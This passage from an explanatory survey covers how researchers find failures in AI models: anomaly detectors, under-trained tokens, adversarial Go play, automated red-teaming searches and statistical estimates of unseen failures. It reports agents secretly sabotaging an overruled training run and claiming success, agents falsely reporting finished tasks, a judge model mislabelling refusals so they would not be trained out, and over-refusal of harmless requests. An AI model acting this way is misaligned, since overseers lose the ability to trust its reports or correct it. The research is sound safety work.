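Detectors did better when they could also study the unlabelled test cases, and the best method then averaged 94 per cent on Mistral and 79 per cent on Llama. A developer could use such a method to reduce a problem that had already started, but not to catch its first occurrence. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that anomaly detection may be useful where the stakes are low, and that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways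 of evaluating them.

### How detection scores can mislead

AUROC summarises performance over every threshold, including those that raise too many false alarms to be useful. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the top-probability detector had an AUROC of 89 per cent for house numbers but caught only 28 per cent of them at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. For fooling images, it had an AUROC of 72 per cent but caught none at the same false-alarm rate.

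A more serious problem is that calculating an AUROC requires labelled anomalies. Experimenters must choose the kinds of anomaly in advance, so the score measures how well the detector finds anomalies that somebody has already imagined. If they also use those anomalies to adjust the detector, the score can be very misleading.

Zhao and colleagues, for example, studied two detectors of adversarial images, which are images an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. They adjusted the detectors using images from only one attack, FGSM, which changes an image in a single step, and then tested them on images from CW, which searches for a very small change that works. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught on a second CIFAR-10 classifier, again with 5 per cent false alarms.

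| Detector | FGSM (used for adjustment) | CW (not used) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical paths | 100% | 31% |
| LID, an older method based on distances to neighbouring activations | 99.9% | 0% |

When Zhao and colleagues selected the critical paths with images from all five attacks in the study, the detector caught 85 per cent of CW images. An unforeseen attack may be more like the case in which it caught 31 per cent. Still, detection sometimes carries over from one kind of anomaly to another. In most cases, paths they selected with adversarial images detected unfamiliar photographs and noise about as well as paths selected for that purpose.

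Choosing a layer is similarly difficult, because an auditor without labelled anomalies can't tell which one works best. On Mistral's addition task, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 89 per cent across layers and 100 per cent at the best layer.

As with scans for rare backdoors, most alarms can be false if bad inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is bad, and a detector catches 95 per cent of bad inputs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 99 per cent. Among a million inputs, the results are:

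| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad inputs | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 good inputs | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Only about 1 in 527 flagged inputs is bad. For half of them to be bad, without the detector missing more bad inputs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if a second check can sort them with little effort, as in some monitoring of live conversations. But if people have to read every flagged input, 50,000 false alarms will probably overwhelm them.

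### Attackers who know about the detector

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and bypassed all of them. They designed their attacks to fool both the detector and the classifier, while the original tests had mostly used attacks aimed only at the classifier. Researchers now expect the designers of a defence to test it against attackers who know how it works.

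The critical-path experiments used standard attacks that targeted the classifier, so the results do not show how well the detector would work against someone trying to evade it. An attack that evades one detector may also evade others if, as Johnston's correlations suggest, most detectors that read activations draw nearly the same distinctions. This weakness matters most where an attacker is likely, because accidental failures are not designed to evade detection.

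### Under-trained tokens

Researchers usually can't measure how many natural anomalies a detector missed, because they can't list them all. Anomalous tokens in a language model are an exception, since the model's vocabulary is a finite list, typically of 32,000 to 260,000 tokens, and a tester can check each one.

Developers build the vocabulary by repeatedly merging pairs of characters or fragments that often occur together in a collection of text. They then train the model, often on different text, in which some of the resulting tokens rarely or never appear. The model may behave strangely when its input contains one of these under-trained tokens. In one example, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons, but described "fortawesome", which contains an under-trained token, as a game about building forts. Some of these tokens are by-products of merging. The fragment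 "rastructure", for instance, helps build the token "Infrastructure" but seldom occurs by itself. According to *LiteToken* (2026), models are more prone to errors on such by-products.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, look for under-trained tokens in the model's weights. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. In many models, a token's input embedding changes substantially only when that token appears in the training text. Otherwise it stays at its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, so a very short embedding suggests an under-trained token. Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and for these the method measures how far the direction of an embedding *e* is from the average *u* of tokens known to be unused:

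distance = 1 − (e·u) / (|e||u|)

A small distance makes a token suspicious. These indicators only rank the tokens, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2 per cent in each model. They used prompts that would make a model repeat a normal token with high probability, and confirmed a suspicious token if the probability of the model repeating it stayed below 1 per cent on every prompt.

| Model | Candidates tested | Confirmed | Confirmation rate |
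|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | 1,280 | 6 | 0.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 999 | 49 | 4.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 21.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 61.8% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 82.6% |

The researchers also checked the whole vocabulary of one model, OLMo v1.7 7B. Of its 49,575 tokens, 191 met the test for an under-trained token, and 175 of these were among the 993 that the indicator ranked most suspicious. Checking the top 2 per cent of the list therefore found 92 per cent of the under-trained tokens, whereas a random 2 per cent would have contained about four. This is unusually good evidence about a detector because the flaws were natural and the researchers checked every candidate.

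The 2 per cent cut-off probably leaves many faulty tokens unchecked in models such as Qwen1.5, where 83 per cent of the candidates turned out to be real. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models with another method, which searches for the tokens that make a model most uncertain about what to write next. Among the top 1,000 candidates, this method found an average of 612 tokens that the model could not repeat, compared with 554 for Land and Bartolo's indicator. On Llama 3.1 8B, the indicator found more after 1,000 candidates (664 to 568) but fewer after 2,000 (935 to 1,164), so neither ranking puts all the faulty tokens first.

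The number of faulty tokens also depends heavily on the oracle. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and between 11.9 and 19.5 per cent of the tokens failed at least one task. The totals for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 128,256 tokens, show how much the definition matters:

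| A token is faulty if the model fails to | Faulty tokens |
|---|---|
| repeat it | 11,733 |
| repeat it or spell it | 16,579 |
| repeat it, spell it or count its characters | 22,026 |

Even the lowest total is 21 times the 556 tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with a same-sized vocabulary. Land and Bartolo checked only the top 2 per cent and counted a token only if the model had almost no chance of producing it, whereas Tang and colleagues counted any reply that did not match exactly. A recall of 92 per cent under the strict definition does not imply a similar recall under the looser one.

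The looser definition does seem to identify tokens that cause errors in use. Tang and colleagues took 2,000 faulty tokens from each of five models and tested them in tasks involving named things, exact copying and computer code. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 71 per cent of the tokens.

Checking every token finds only failures that a single token can cause. Hruss (2026) reports in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* that Claude Opus 5 gave very strange replies to the words "see the below" followed by a dash, apparently treating them as the start of a document to continue. These words are common, so an indicator of under-trained tokens is unlikely to flag them. A vocabulary the size of Llama's allows about 16 billion pairs of tokens, so a tester who wants to cover longer phrases has to search for failures rather than check every phrase.

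## Searches for new failures in real models

A tester who searches a model with no planted flaws can count the failures they find but not the ones they miss. Some evidence about misses comes from flaws that turn up after a model has passed earlier tests, and from unsuccessful searches for a named behaviour.

### An early example from the game of Go

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. It learned by playing millions of games against itself, so its training had many chances to expose and correct serious weaknesses.

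In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program. This adversary played repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo's network, and training reinforced the moves that led to wins. A Go program normally plans ahead as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for positions that KataGo in particular would misjudge.

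The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under a strict computer scoring rule. Go players objected that KataGo had won those games by human conventions. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new adversary, which won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The new adversary let KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, then encircled and captured the surrounding stones. It was otherwise a weak player. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

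Success is unusually clear-cut in a game because the rules decide who won, so a program can score millions of attempts without labels or a judging model. But someone still has to choose which rules to use, as the dispute over passing shows.

The flaw was hard to repair. KataGo's developers added positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested this approach, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Newly trained adversaries won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of games against the three, respectively. Some of the defences stopped the earlier attacks, so a tester who reran only those attacks would have concluded that the repair had worked. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the ring trick.

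### The propensity bound

An investigator agent can learn to write prompts for a language model much as the Go adversary learned to choose moves, but only if its attempts get different scores. If a behaviour appears in one reply in a million, almost every attempt scores zero and the agent has nothing to learn from. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce describes this problem in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*.

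Transluce proposed a smoother score, the propensity bound (PRBO), in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (June 2025). According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, it gives a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies match a plain-language description. Transluce used it to train agents that write realistic prompts for open-weight models.

Let S(x, y) be a judge's score for how clearly reply *y* to prompt *x* shows the behaviour. The agent looks for prompts that raise

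L(x) = log of the average of exp(λS(x, y)) over the target model's replies

where λ sets how much the score counts. To estimate this without waiting for a rare reply, the tester samples replies from a second model, the proposal, which shows the behaviour more readily. If the target would write *y* with probability p(y|x) and the proposal with probability q(y|x), the reward, as *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) restates it, is

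R(x, y) = λS(x, y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)

The average of *R* over the proposal's replies can't exceed L(x). The two probabilities correct for the proposal being more likely to show the behaviour, and the average of some numbers' logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the numbers' average.

Suppose λ is 20, the judge gives a reply a score of 1, and the proposal had a 10 per cent chance of writing it. If the target had one chance in a million of writing the same reply, *R* is 20 − 13.8 + 2.3 = 8.5. A reworded prompt that raises the target's chance to one in 100,000 raises *R* to 10.8. A hundred ordinary replies to each prompt would probably not show the behaviour, but the agent can still learn from *R* that the second prompt is better.

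Later in training, the target may start to show the behaviour in its own replies. A combined reward takes the higher of *R* for a proposal reply and λS for one of the target's own replies, and subtracts log 2 so that the result is still a lower bound.

A high value is evidence that the target has some tendency towards the behaviour, but a low value is much weaker evidence that it has none, because the proposal may express the behaviour in words the target would almost never use. The bound then stays low even if the target often shows the behaviour in other wording.

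### Searching over the features of ordinary requests

*BLOOM-WILT* warns that, without extra constraints, optimised searches often find prompts no user would type or replies the model would almost never give. Its proposed method has a single setting that trades plausibility against success in bringing out the target behaviour.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, search over the features of a prompt instead of its exact wording. Their tool, SURF, needs only black-box access and works as follows:

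1. The tester writes a rubric for a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. SURF picks up to five features from a long list, such as "is in Russian" or "asks for a yes-or-no answer", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A round usually has 360 prompts.
3. The target model answers, and a judging model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric.
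4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts so far. It gives each feature a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it.
5. In the next round, SURF picks features in proportion to their weights.

If two prompts that ask for a yes-or-no answer score 90 and 80, and a prompt in Russian scores 30, the yes-or-no feature has a weight of 170 and the Russian feature has a weight of 30. The next round will pick the yes-or-no feature nearly six times as often. Because each search tends to settle on one group of features, the researchers usually run 15 searches in parallel.

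Some failures are obvious. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 13. For five of the seven models tested, the next table shows the share of the search's 75 final results in which the model actually failed.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring distress or other needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
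|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

These figures aren't failure rates in ordinary use, because the search selects the worst prompts it can find. Low figures are also ambiguous. For the mathematics column, Murray and colleagues suggest that the models may handle this behaviour well or that SURF may be worse at finding its failures. The search may also work better on some models than others, because its list of features came from Tülu 3's training data. Tülu 3 had the highest figure of the seven models in three of the five columns.

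To check that the failures weren't flukes, the researchers took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt 20 times and collected 100 answers to every version. Except in mathematics, average failure rates were generally in the tens of per cent, and rewording lowered them only slightly, which means that many similar prompts can trigger the same weakness.

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic fellowship project, searches for categories of query, such as "in Chinese, and asks about family roles". One model proposes categories and another writes realistic queries that fit them, both trained on public data such as logs of real conversations. A third model scores how badly each answer violates a written principle, for example that the assistant should not be sexist. A category's score is the average over its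 queries. A filter also identifies queries that openly ask for bad behaviour, so that the search favours surprising failures.

One search method uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories. The other keeps a pool of the worst queries found so far, asks a strong language model what they have in common, and tests the resulting category along with simpler versions of it. Across seven models and 12 principles, both methods found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries. The second method usually found them faster.

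Some violations depended on a combination of prompt features. One model was far more likely to write that AI would rule humanity when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. Other ordinary questions led to fearmongering about migrants in Paris and sexist names for university courses.

Finding a category of queries on which a model often fails is more informative about its behavior after release than finding a single bad prompt. If one query in 100,000 falls into a category and the model fails on half of them, a service with 100 million queries a day would fail in this way 500 times a day. But Rahn and colleagues measured efficiency by the score of the worst category found, which shows how quickly a search finds one serious problem but not how many others remain.

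### WeirdChat and a search that found nothing

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) is a public catalogue of unexpected behaviour found by automated search. It contains more than 1,300 patterns and more than 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. Inkling made a sexual advance in response to a question about cleaning grout. When a seriously ill user was worried about the cost to their family, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged the user to end their life.

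The researchers used a white-box method that evolves prompts towards a chosen behaviour, and a black-box method that generates and tests prompts in bulk. They then grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many new replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appeared in 1 per cent of replies and others in almost all of them.

Gemma 4 31B was the judge, using a rubric of yes-or-no questions for each behaviour. Automated searches tend to exploit any gap in the rubric. An early self-harm rubric, for instance, counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. To correct this, a person labelled transcripts that the search had found, and a language model revised the rubric wherever the judge's labels differed from the person's. This was repeated until the two sets of labels consistently matched.

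This procedure is probably better at removing false alarms than at recovering misses, because a reviewer is less likely to see a reply that a draft rubric wrongly passes. Gemma 4 31B is also one of the six models in the catalogue, so it judged its own replies and may have overlooked faults it shares.

For some behaviours, the searches found nothing. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, roughly a million attempts found no prompt that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. If those attempts had been a random sample of real conversations, this would suggest that the behaviours occur in at most a few conversations per million, but the prompts came from the search rather than from users, so they were not such a sample.

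This null result is worth taking seriously because searches of the same kind did find other failures in this model, and limited-parameter finetuning, a quite different method, also gave no sign of these two behaviours.

But WeirdChat covers only behaviour that a single message can trigger. A search of this kind could miss a failure that builds up over several turns, such as Gemma 3 27B's expressions of distress, no matter how many attempts it made. The result is good evidence that single prompts seldom trigger these two behaviours, at least in a form the judge recognises, but it provides no evidence about behaviours that nobody put on the list.

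### People exploring live agents

People can notice a failure that they didn't set out to find. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six AI agents their own email accounts, long-term memory, unrestricted command-line access and a place in a group chat. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own isolated virtual machine. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents as ordinary users would or tried to break them through methods such as impersonation and attempts to exhaust the machines' resources.

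The study describes eleven cases and at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information, used resources without limit and passed unsafe practices on to one another. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise.

In the first case, a researcher asked someone else's agent to keep a fictional password secret. The agent revealed that a secret existed, and the researcher asked it to delete the email concerned, but it had no tool for doing so. After the researcher twice approved a more drastic option, the agent reset its email client and lost access to its mail, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. A search that scores one reply at a time would miss most of this, because the harm developed over several days and depended on what happened to the mailbox.

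Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates. They argue that one concrete counterexample is enough to show that a vulnerability exists, whereas showing that a system is robust takes extensive evidence. That reasoning is sound for the failures they found, but it is less clear how far those failures carry over to other systems, because the researchers let untrusted people talk to agents directly, against the software's security advice. The study also reports some failed attempts, but a failed attempt by one of twenty volunteers over two weeks is weak evidence that a defence works.

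### Case studies from simulated workplaces

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) devised situations in which an agent could do serious harm and wrote them up as simulated jobs. They ran these with the automated auditing tool Petri and read the transcripts. Their report, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published by Anthropic, describes four failures: secretly changing code, helping a user conceal fraud, falsely labelling another model's behaviour, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

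In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a research project that would remove certain concepts from a model during training. After objecting and being overruled, it replaced the files for the operation with zeros, so that the training run had no effect, and reported success. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked directly whether the run had used the approved files.

The researchers then ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change once. The other ten models never hid one in their 200 combined runs, although most of them sometimes interfered openly.

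The ten clean results are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers developed the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Lynch and colleagues warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find the version most likely to make it fail. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that the situation might be a test, so it is hard to know how it would act in a real job.

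The researchers discovered the false labels while reviewing audit transcripts. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had given some wrong verdicts, and the errors favoured models that had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. To investigate, the researchers collected 18 transcripts of such refusals and asked several models whether the agent had followed its instructions, to which the correct answer was always no.

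Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of calls when it was told in the prompt that a "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and in 16.7 per cent when it was told that a "yes" would be. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced the 85.6 per cent to 6.7 per cent, mostly because the model then declined to give either label.

People found this failure by reading transcripts, without a rubric for it. The failure is also relevant to the automated searches of language models described here, because they use a model to score replies. If that model's verdict depends on how somebody will use the verdict, it can record failures as passes, and running more searches with the same judge would not reveal the error.

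### What the searches count

Because recall is unavailable, researchers report other measures. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report several at once. Their search covers six threat categories, including data leaks, misuse of tools and deliberate underperformance, and they define

coverage = categories with at least one finding / categories on the list

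In this search, novelty is measured by how far a finding is from the starting prompts and from published attacks, and diversity by how much the prompts differ from one another. The search has to meet minimum levels of coverage and diversity within a limit of 1,000 prompts. On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, it found 47 vulnerabilities, while three human experts found 12 under the same limit.

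The researchers then removed or changed one requirement at a time:

| Search | Vulnerabilities | Categories reached | Novel findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requirements | 47 | 6 of 6 | 12 |
| No diversity requirement | 39 | 4 of 6 | 6 |
| No coverage requirement | 44 | 2 of 6 | 10 |
| Budget of 2,000 prompts | 49 | 6 of 6 | 12 |
| No limit on prompts | 52 | 6 of 6 | 13 |

Without the coverage requirement, the search still found 44 vulnerabilities, but all of them were in two categories. A search can therefore find many vulnerabilities and still miss whole categories. The coverage score doesn't reflect how many vulnerabilities were found in each category, because one is enough for the category to count as covered. A set of standard attack templates found only 18 vulnerabilities, but at least one was in each category, so its coverage would also be complete by this formula.

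In the last two rows, doubling the budget added only two flaws, which shows that this method was running out of new findings but not that the model had few flaws left. The searches by human experts and with templates had also ended at some point, and Wei and colleagues found more flaws by searching differently. Diversity can also fall as a search improves in other ways. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), the diversity of the prompts rose at first and then fell slightly in later rounds of training, while their fluency and their success in eliciting the behaviour kept increasing.

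Counts of distinct failures depend on how researchers group them. WeirdChat's 1,300 patterns are groups of similar prompts, averaging about 135 transcripts each. A stricter definition of similarity would produce more patterns. Several patterns may also share one underlying weakness. Researchers can compare two methods' efficiency by findings per query or per hour if both use the same model, judge and grouping. Figures from separate studies are rarely comparable.

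### Harms missing from the list

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (September 2026), Gaikwad argues that people have confused efficiency with coverage. Several studies had found that automated red teaming beats human testers on standard benchmarks, and some readers concluded that human testers were becoming unnecessary. A benchmark fixes the list of harms in advance, so an automated attacker can search that list faster than a person but cannot detect harms missing from it. Benchmark designers mostly write in English with American or British law and institutions in mind, so Gaikwad expects the missing harms to fall mainly on people who speak other languages and live elsewhere.

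The paper compares this with two older cases in which the tests were sound for what they covered. Academic cryptographers spent years testing the mathematics of their systems, but Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993 and traced almost all of it to faulty implementation and human procedure. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

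Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, with 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The model gave no unsafe replies in English. Machine translations of the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe replies out of 375 (9.3 per cent), which an English-only test would have missed.

The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that a clean result in one language may not carry over to another. However, a small model judged the replies, and no native speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The reported probability of such a difference arising by chance, about 1 in 770, is also too low because the calculation treats the same 75 requests in five languages as 375 independent requests.

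But the harms were the same in every language, so the experiment found new inputs for known kinds of failure and no new kind. Once a person had decided to include other languages, software did the translating, testing and judging in about two hours. Searches over features can also include language, as the Chinese-language category found by Rahn and colleagues shows. Automation can therefore cover more people than Gaikwad's argument may suggest, if someone includes their languages and circumstances in the search.

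Gaikwad proposes scoring red teaming separately on how efficiently it searches a stated list of harms and how quickly it adds harms that nobody had listed. Benchmarks would also have to declare which languages, legal systems and uses they leave out, so readers could see some of the gaps behind a clean result. The second score would reward testers with different backgrounds for what they notice, but the total number of unlisted harms would still be unknown. If testers found few new harms in a month, that could mean that few remain or that these testers are not the right people to find them.

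## Statistical estimates of failures not yet seen

Searching a real model for failures produces a list of those found, but doesn't show how many exist in total. Statisticians can estimate some of what is missing, but they have to separate two questions: how many kinds of failure have not appeared in any test, and how often the model would produce a specific failure that never appeared in testing. Nobody can look for a kind of failure they haven't thought of, so statisticians have to estimate the number of unseen kinds from the pattern of the kinds already seen.

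### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a failure occurs on a share *p* of inputs, and a tester runs *n* independent tests. The chance that none of them shows the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. So after *n* tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that

p ≤ 3/n

According to the rule of three, if n independent random tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, n tests without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

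Ten thousand clean tests therefore put an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the failure rate. A service that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail up to 30,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester would need 300 million clean tests.

The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show how far below that limit the true rate lies. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that if the rate is far below 1/n, n tests will almost always show zero failures, so they can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

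The limit also holds only if the judging model recognises every failure. If it recognises only a share *s* of them, the limit after *n* clean tests rises to 3/(*sn*). With a judge that misses 40 per cent of failures, for example, the limit after 10,000 clean tests is 0.05 per cent instead of 0.03. If the judge can't recognise the failure at all, clean tests set no limit.

### Counting kinds of failure like species

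An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest catches many common species but misses many rare ones, and wants to know how many species remain unseen. Software testers have a similar problem, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating testing in the same way. Each test input is a captured insect, and its species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as the path the input takes through the program or the error it causes.

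The species that turned up only once or twice are the most informative about how many were missed. If many species appear only once in the sample, the ecologist has probably missed many more that are about as rare, whereas if almost every species appears dozens of times, there are probably few unseen species of similar abundance.

The estimate of the chance that the next test shows something new comes from I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it grew out of Good's code-breaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Let pᵢ be the chance that a test shows kind *i*, and let f₁ be the number of kinds seen exactly once. Kind *i* appears exactly once in *n* tests with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the *n* tests could be the one that shows it. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives

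(expected f₁)/n = sum over all kinds of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term on the right is the chance that *n* − 1 tests all miss kind *i* and the next one shows it. If a test can show only one kind, the sum is the chance that the next test shows a new kind, so f₁/n estimates that chance. Strictly, this is the chance after *n* − 1 tests rather than *n*, as *Forking* (2026) explains in its derivation, but with thousands of tests the difference is tiny.

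The statistician Anne Chao's estimate of the total number of kinds also uses f₂, the number seen exactly twice:

total kinds ≈ kinds seen + f₁²/(2f₂)

To see why, let λ be the number of times a rare kind should appear in *n* tests. The chances that the kind appears zero times, once and twice are about e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. If *K* kinds all have the same λ, then on average f₁ is Kλe^−λ and f₂ is Kλ²e^−λ/2. Substituting these averages into f₁²/(2f₂) gives Ke^−λ, the average number of kinds not seen. If some kinds are rarer than others, the true number of unseen kinds is larger than the formula gives, so Chao's estimate is best read as a minimum.

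Suppose 10,000 tests find 40 kinds of failure, 12 of them seen once and 6 seen twice. The chance that the next test shows a new kind is about 12/10,000, or 0.12 per cent. The estimated total is 40 + 144/12 = 52 kinds, so the tests have found about 77 per cent of them. Coverage is much higher when measured by probability, because about 99.88 per cent of inputs would show either no failure or a kind already found. On a service with 100 million requests a day, the remaining 0.12 per cent would still be about 120,000 requests a day showing kinds of failure that the tests missed.

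Neither estimate can account for failures that are far rarer than those in the sample. If the same model had another 1,000 kinds of failure, each occurring once in a billion inputs, 10,000 tests would have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing any of them. The estimates would therefore almost certainly still be 0.12 per cent and 52 kinds, although the true total would be over 1,000 kinds and the extra ones would together cause about 100 failures a day.

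A tester can also estimate how many new kinds further testing would find. If the extra tests number *t* times the original ones, the Good-Toulmin estimate is

new kinds ≈ t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

where f₃ is the number of kinds seen three times, and so on. In the example, suppose the other 22 kinds each appeared ten times. Another 5,000 tests (t = 0.5) should reveal about 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 new kinds. But for 30,000 more tests (t = 3), the term for the common kinds alone is 22 × 3¹⁰, or about 1.3 million, and the answer is meaningless. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the estimate performs well up to t = 1, which means doubling the sample, and can become unstable beyond that.

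### Where the species estimates fail

These formulas assume that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution. Most of the searches described so far break this assumption by design. In the fuzzing loop, an input that shows something new becomes the starting point for many more. Suppose a fuzzer makes ten variants of each input that showed one of the 12 singletons, and every variant shows the same failure as its original. Each of the 12 kinds now appears eleven times, so f₁ drops to zero, and so does the estimated chance of a new discovery, although the variants provide no information about the rest of the model. A search that rewards novelty can instead push the estimate up.

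Böhme knew about this problem and tested how much it matters by running the popular fuzzer AFL on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months of computing time. The errors in the estimates were reasonably small and shrank as the number of inputs grew. This is good evidence that the estimates are reliable for program paths in conventional software, where a fuzzer may run billions of inputs. Searches of language models usually run far fewer inputs and concentrate on one behaviour at a time, so the evidence is much weaker for them.

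Böhme also gives an upper limit on the remaining risk when testers have found no vulnerabilities. If the tester counts program paths as species, and any input that exposes a vulnerability would count as a new species, then the chance of exposing one with the next input can't exceed the chance of discovering a new species. If a long run finds few new paths, the estimated limit is therefore low. This method is hard to apply to neural networks because they run nearly the same code on every input. A tester could group activations into species instead, but a harmful reply may fall into the same group as thousands of harmless ones.

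Grouping failures is also difficult, because a stricter definition of similarity creates more kinds that appear only once. If a judging model wrongly labels 12 ordinary failures as 12 new kinds, it doubles both f₁ in the example and the estimated chance of a discovery. Species estimates also leave out any kind of failure that the oracle records as a pass, however often it occurs.

It is unclear whether anyone has applied these estimates to kinds of failure in a neural network. *Forking* uses Good-Turing for a related purpose, to predict how often a stretch of text will continue in a way that never appeared in the training data. The estimates closely tracked how this rate falls as the stretch becomes more common, but they were too low overall. A fair test on failures would need a random sample of real conversations, read by people or models that are not working from a fixed list of harms.

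### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

When the tester knows which failure to look for, each test can provide more than a pass or a fail. A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt may produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of the harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Two prompts that passed a single test may have elicitation probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹², and only the first should concern a developer.

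The method estimates how high the worst elicitation probability will be among far more prompts than the tester has tried. It first converts each probability *p* to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Higher scores mean higher probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, shows that the largest of many random values tends to follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the type called Gumbel, for which the chance that a value exceeds *x* is

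1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ and β are constants. When *x* is large, the inner term e^(−(x − μ)/β) is small, and 1 − exp(−ε) is nearly ε for small ε. So the chance of exceeding *x* is about e^(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line in *x*:

log(share of prompts with a score above x) ≈ ax + b

with *a* negative. Let Q(n) be the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Substituting 1/n for the share gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

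Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The tester fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set, calculates Q for the number of prompts expected after release, and converts the result back to a probability.

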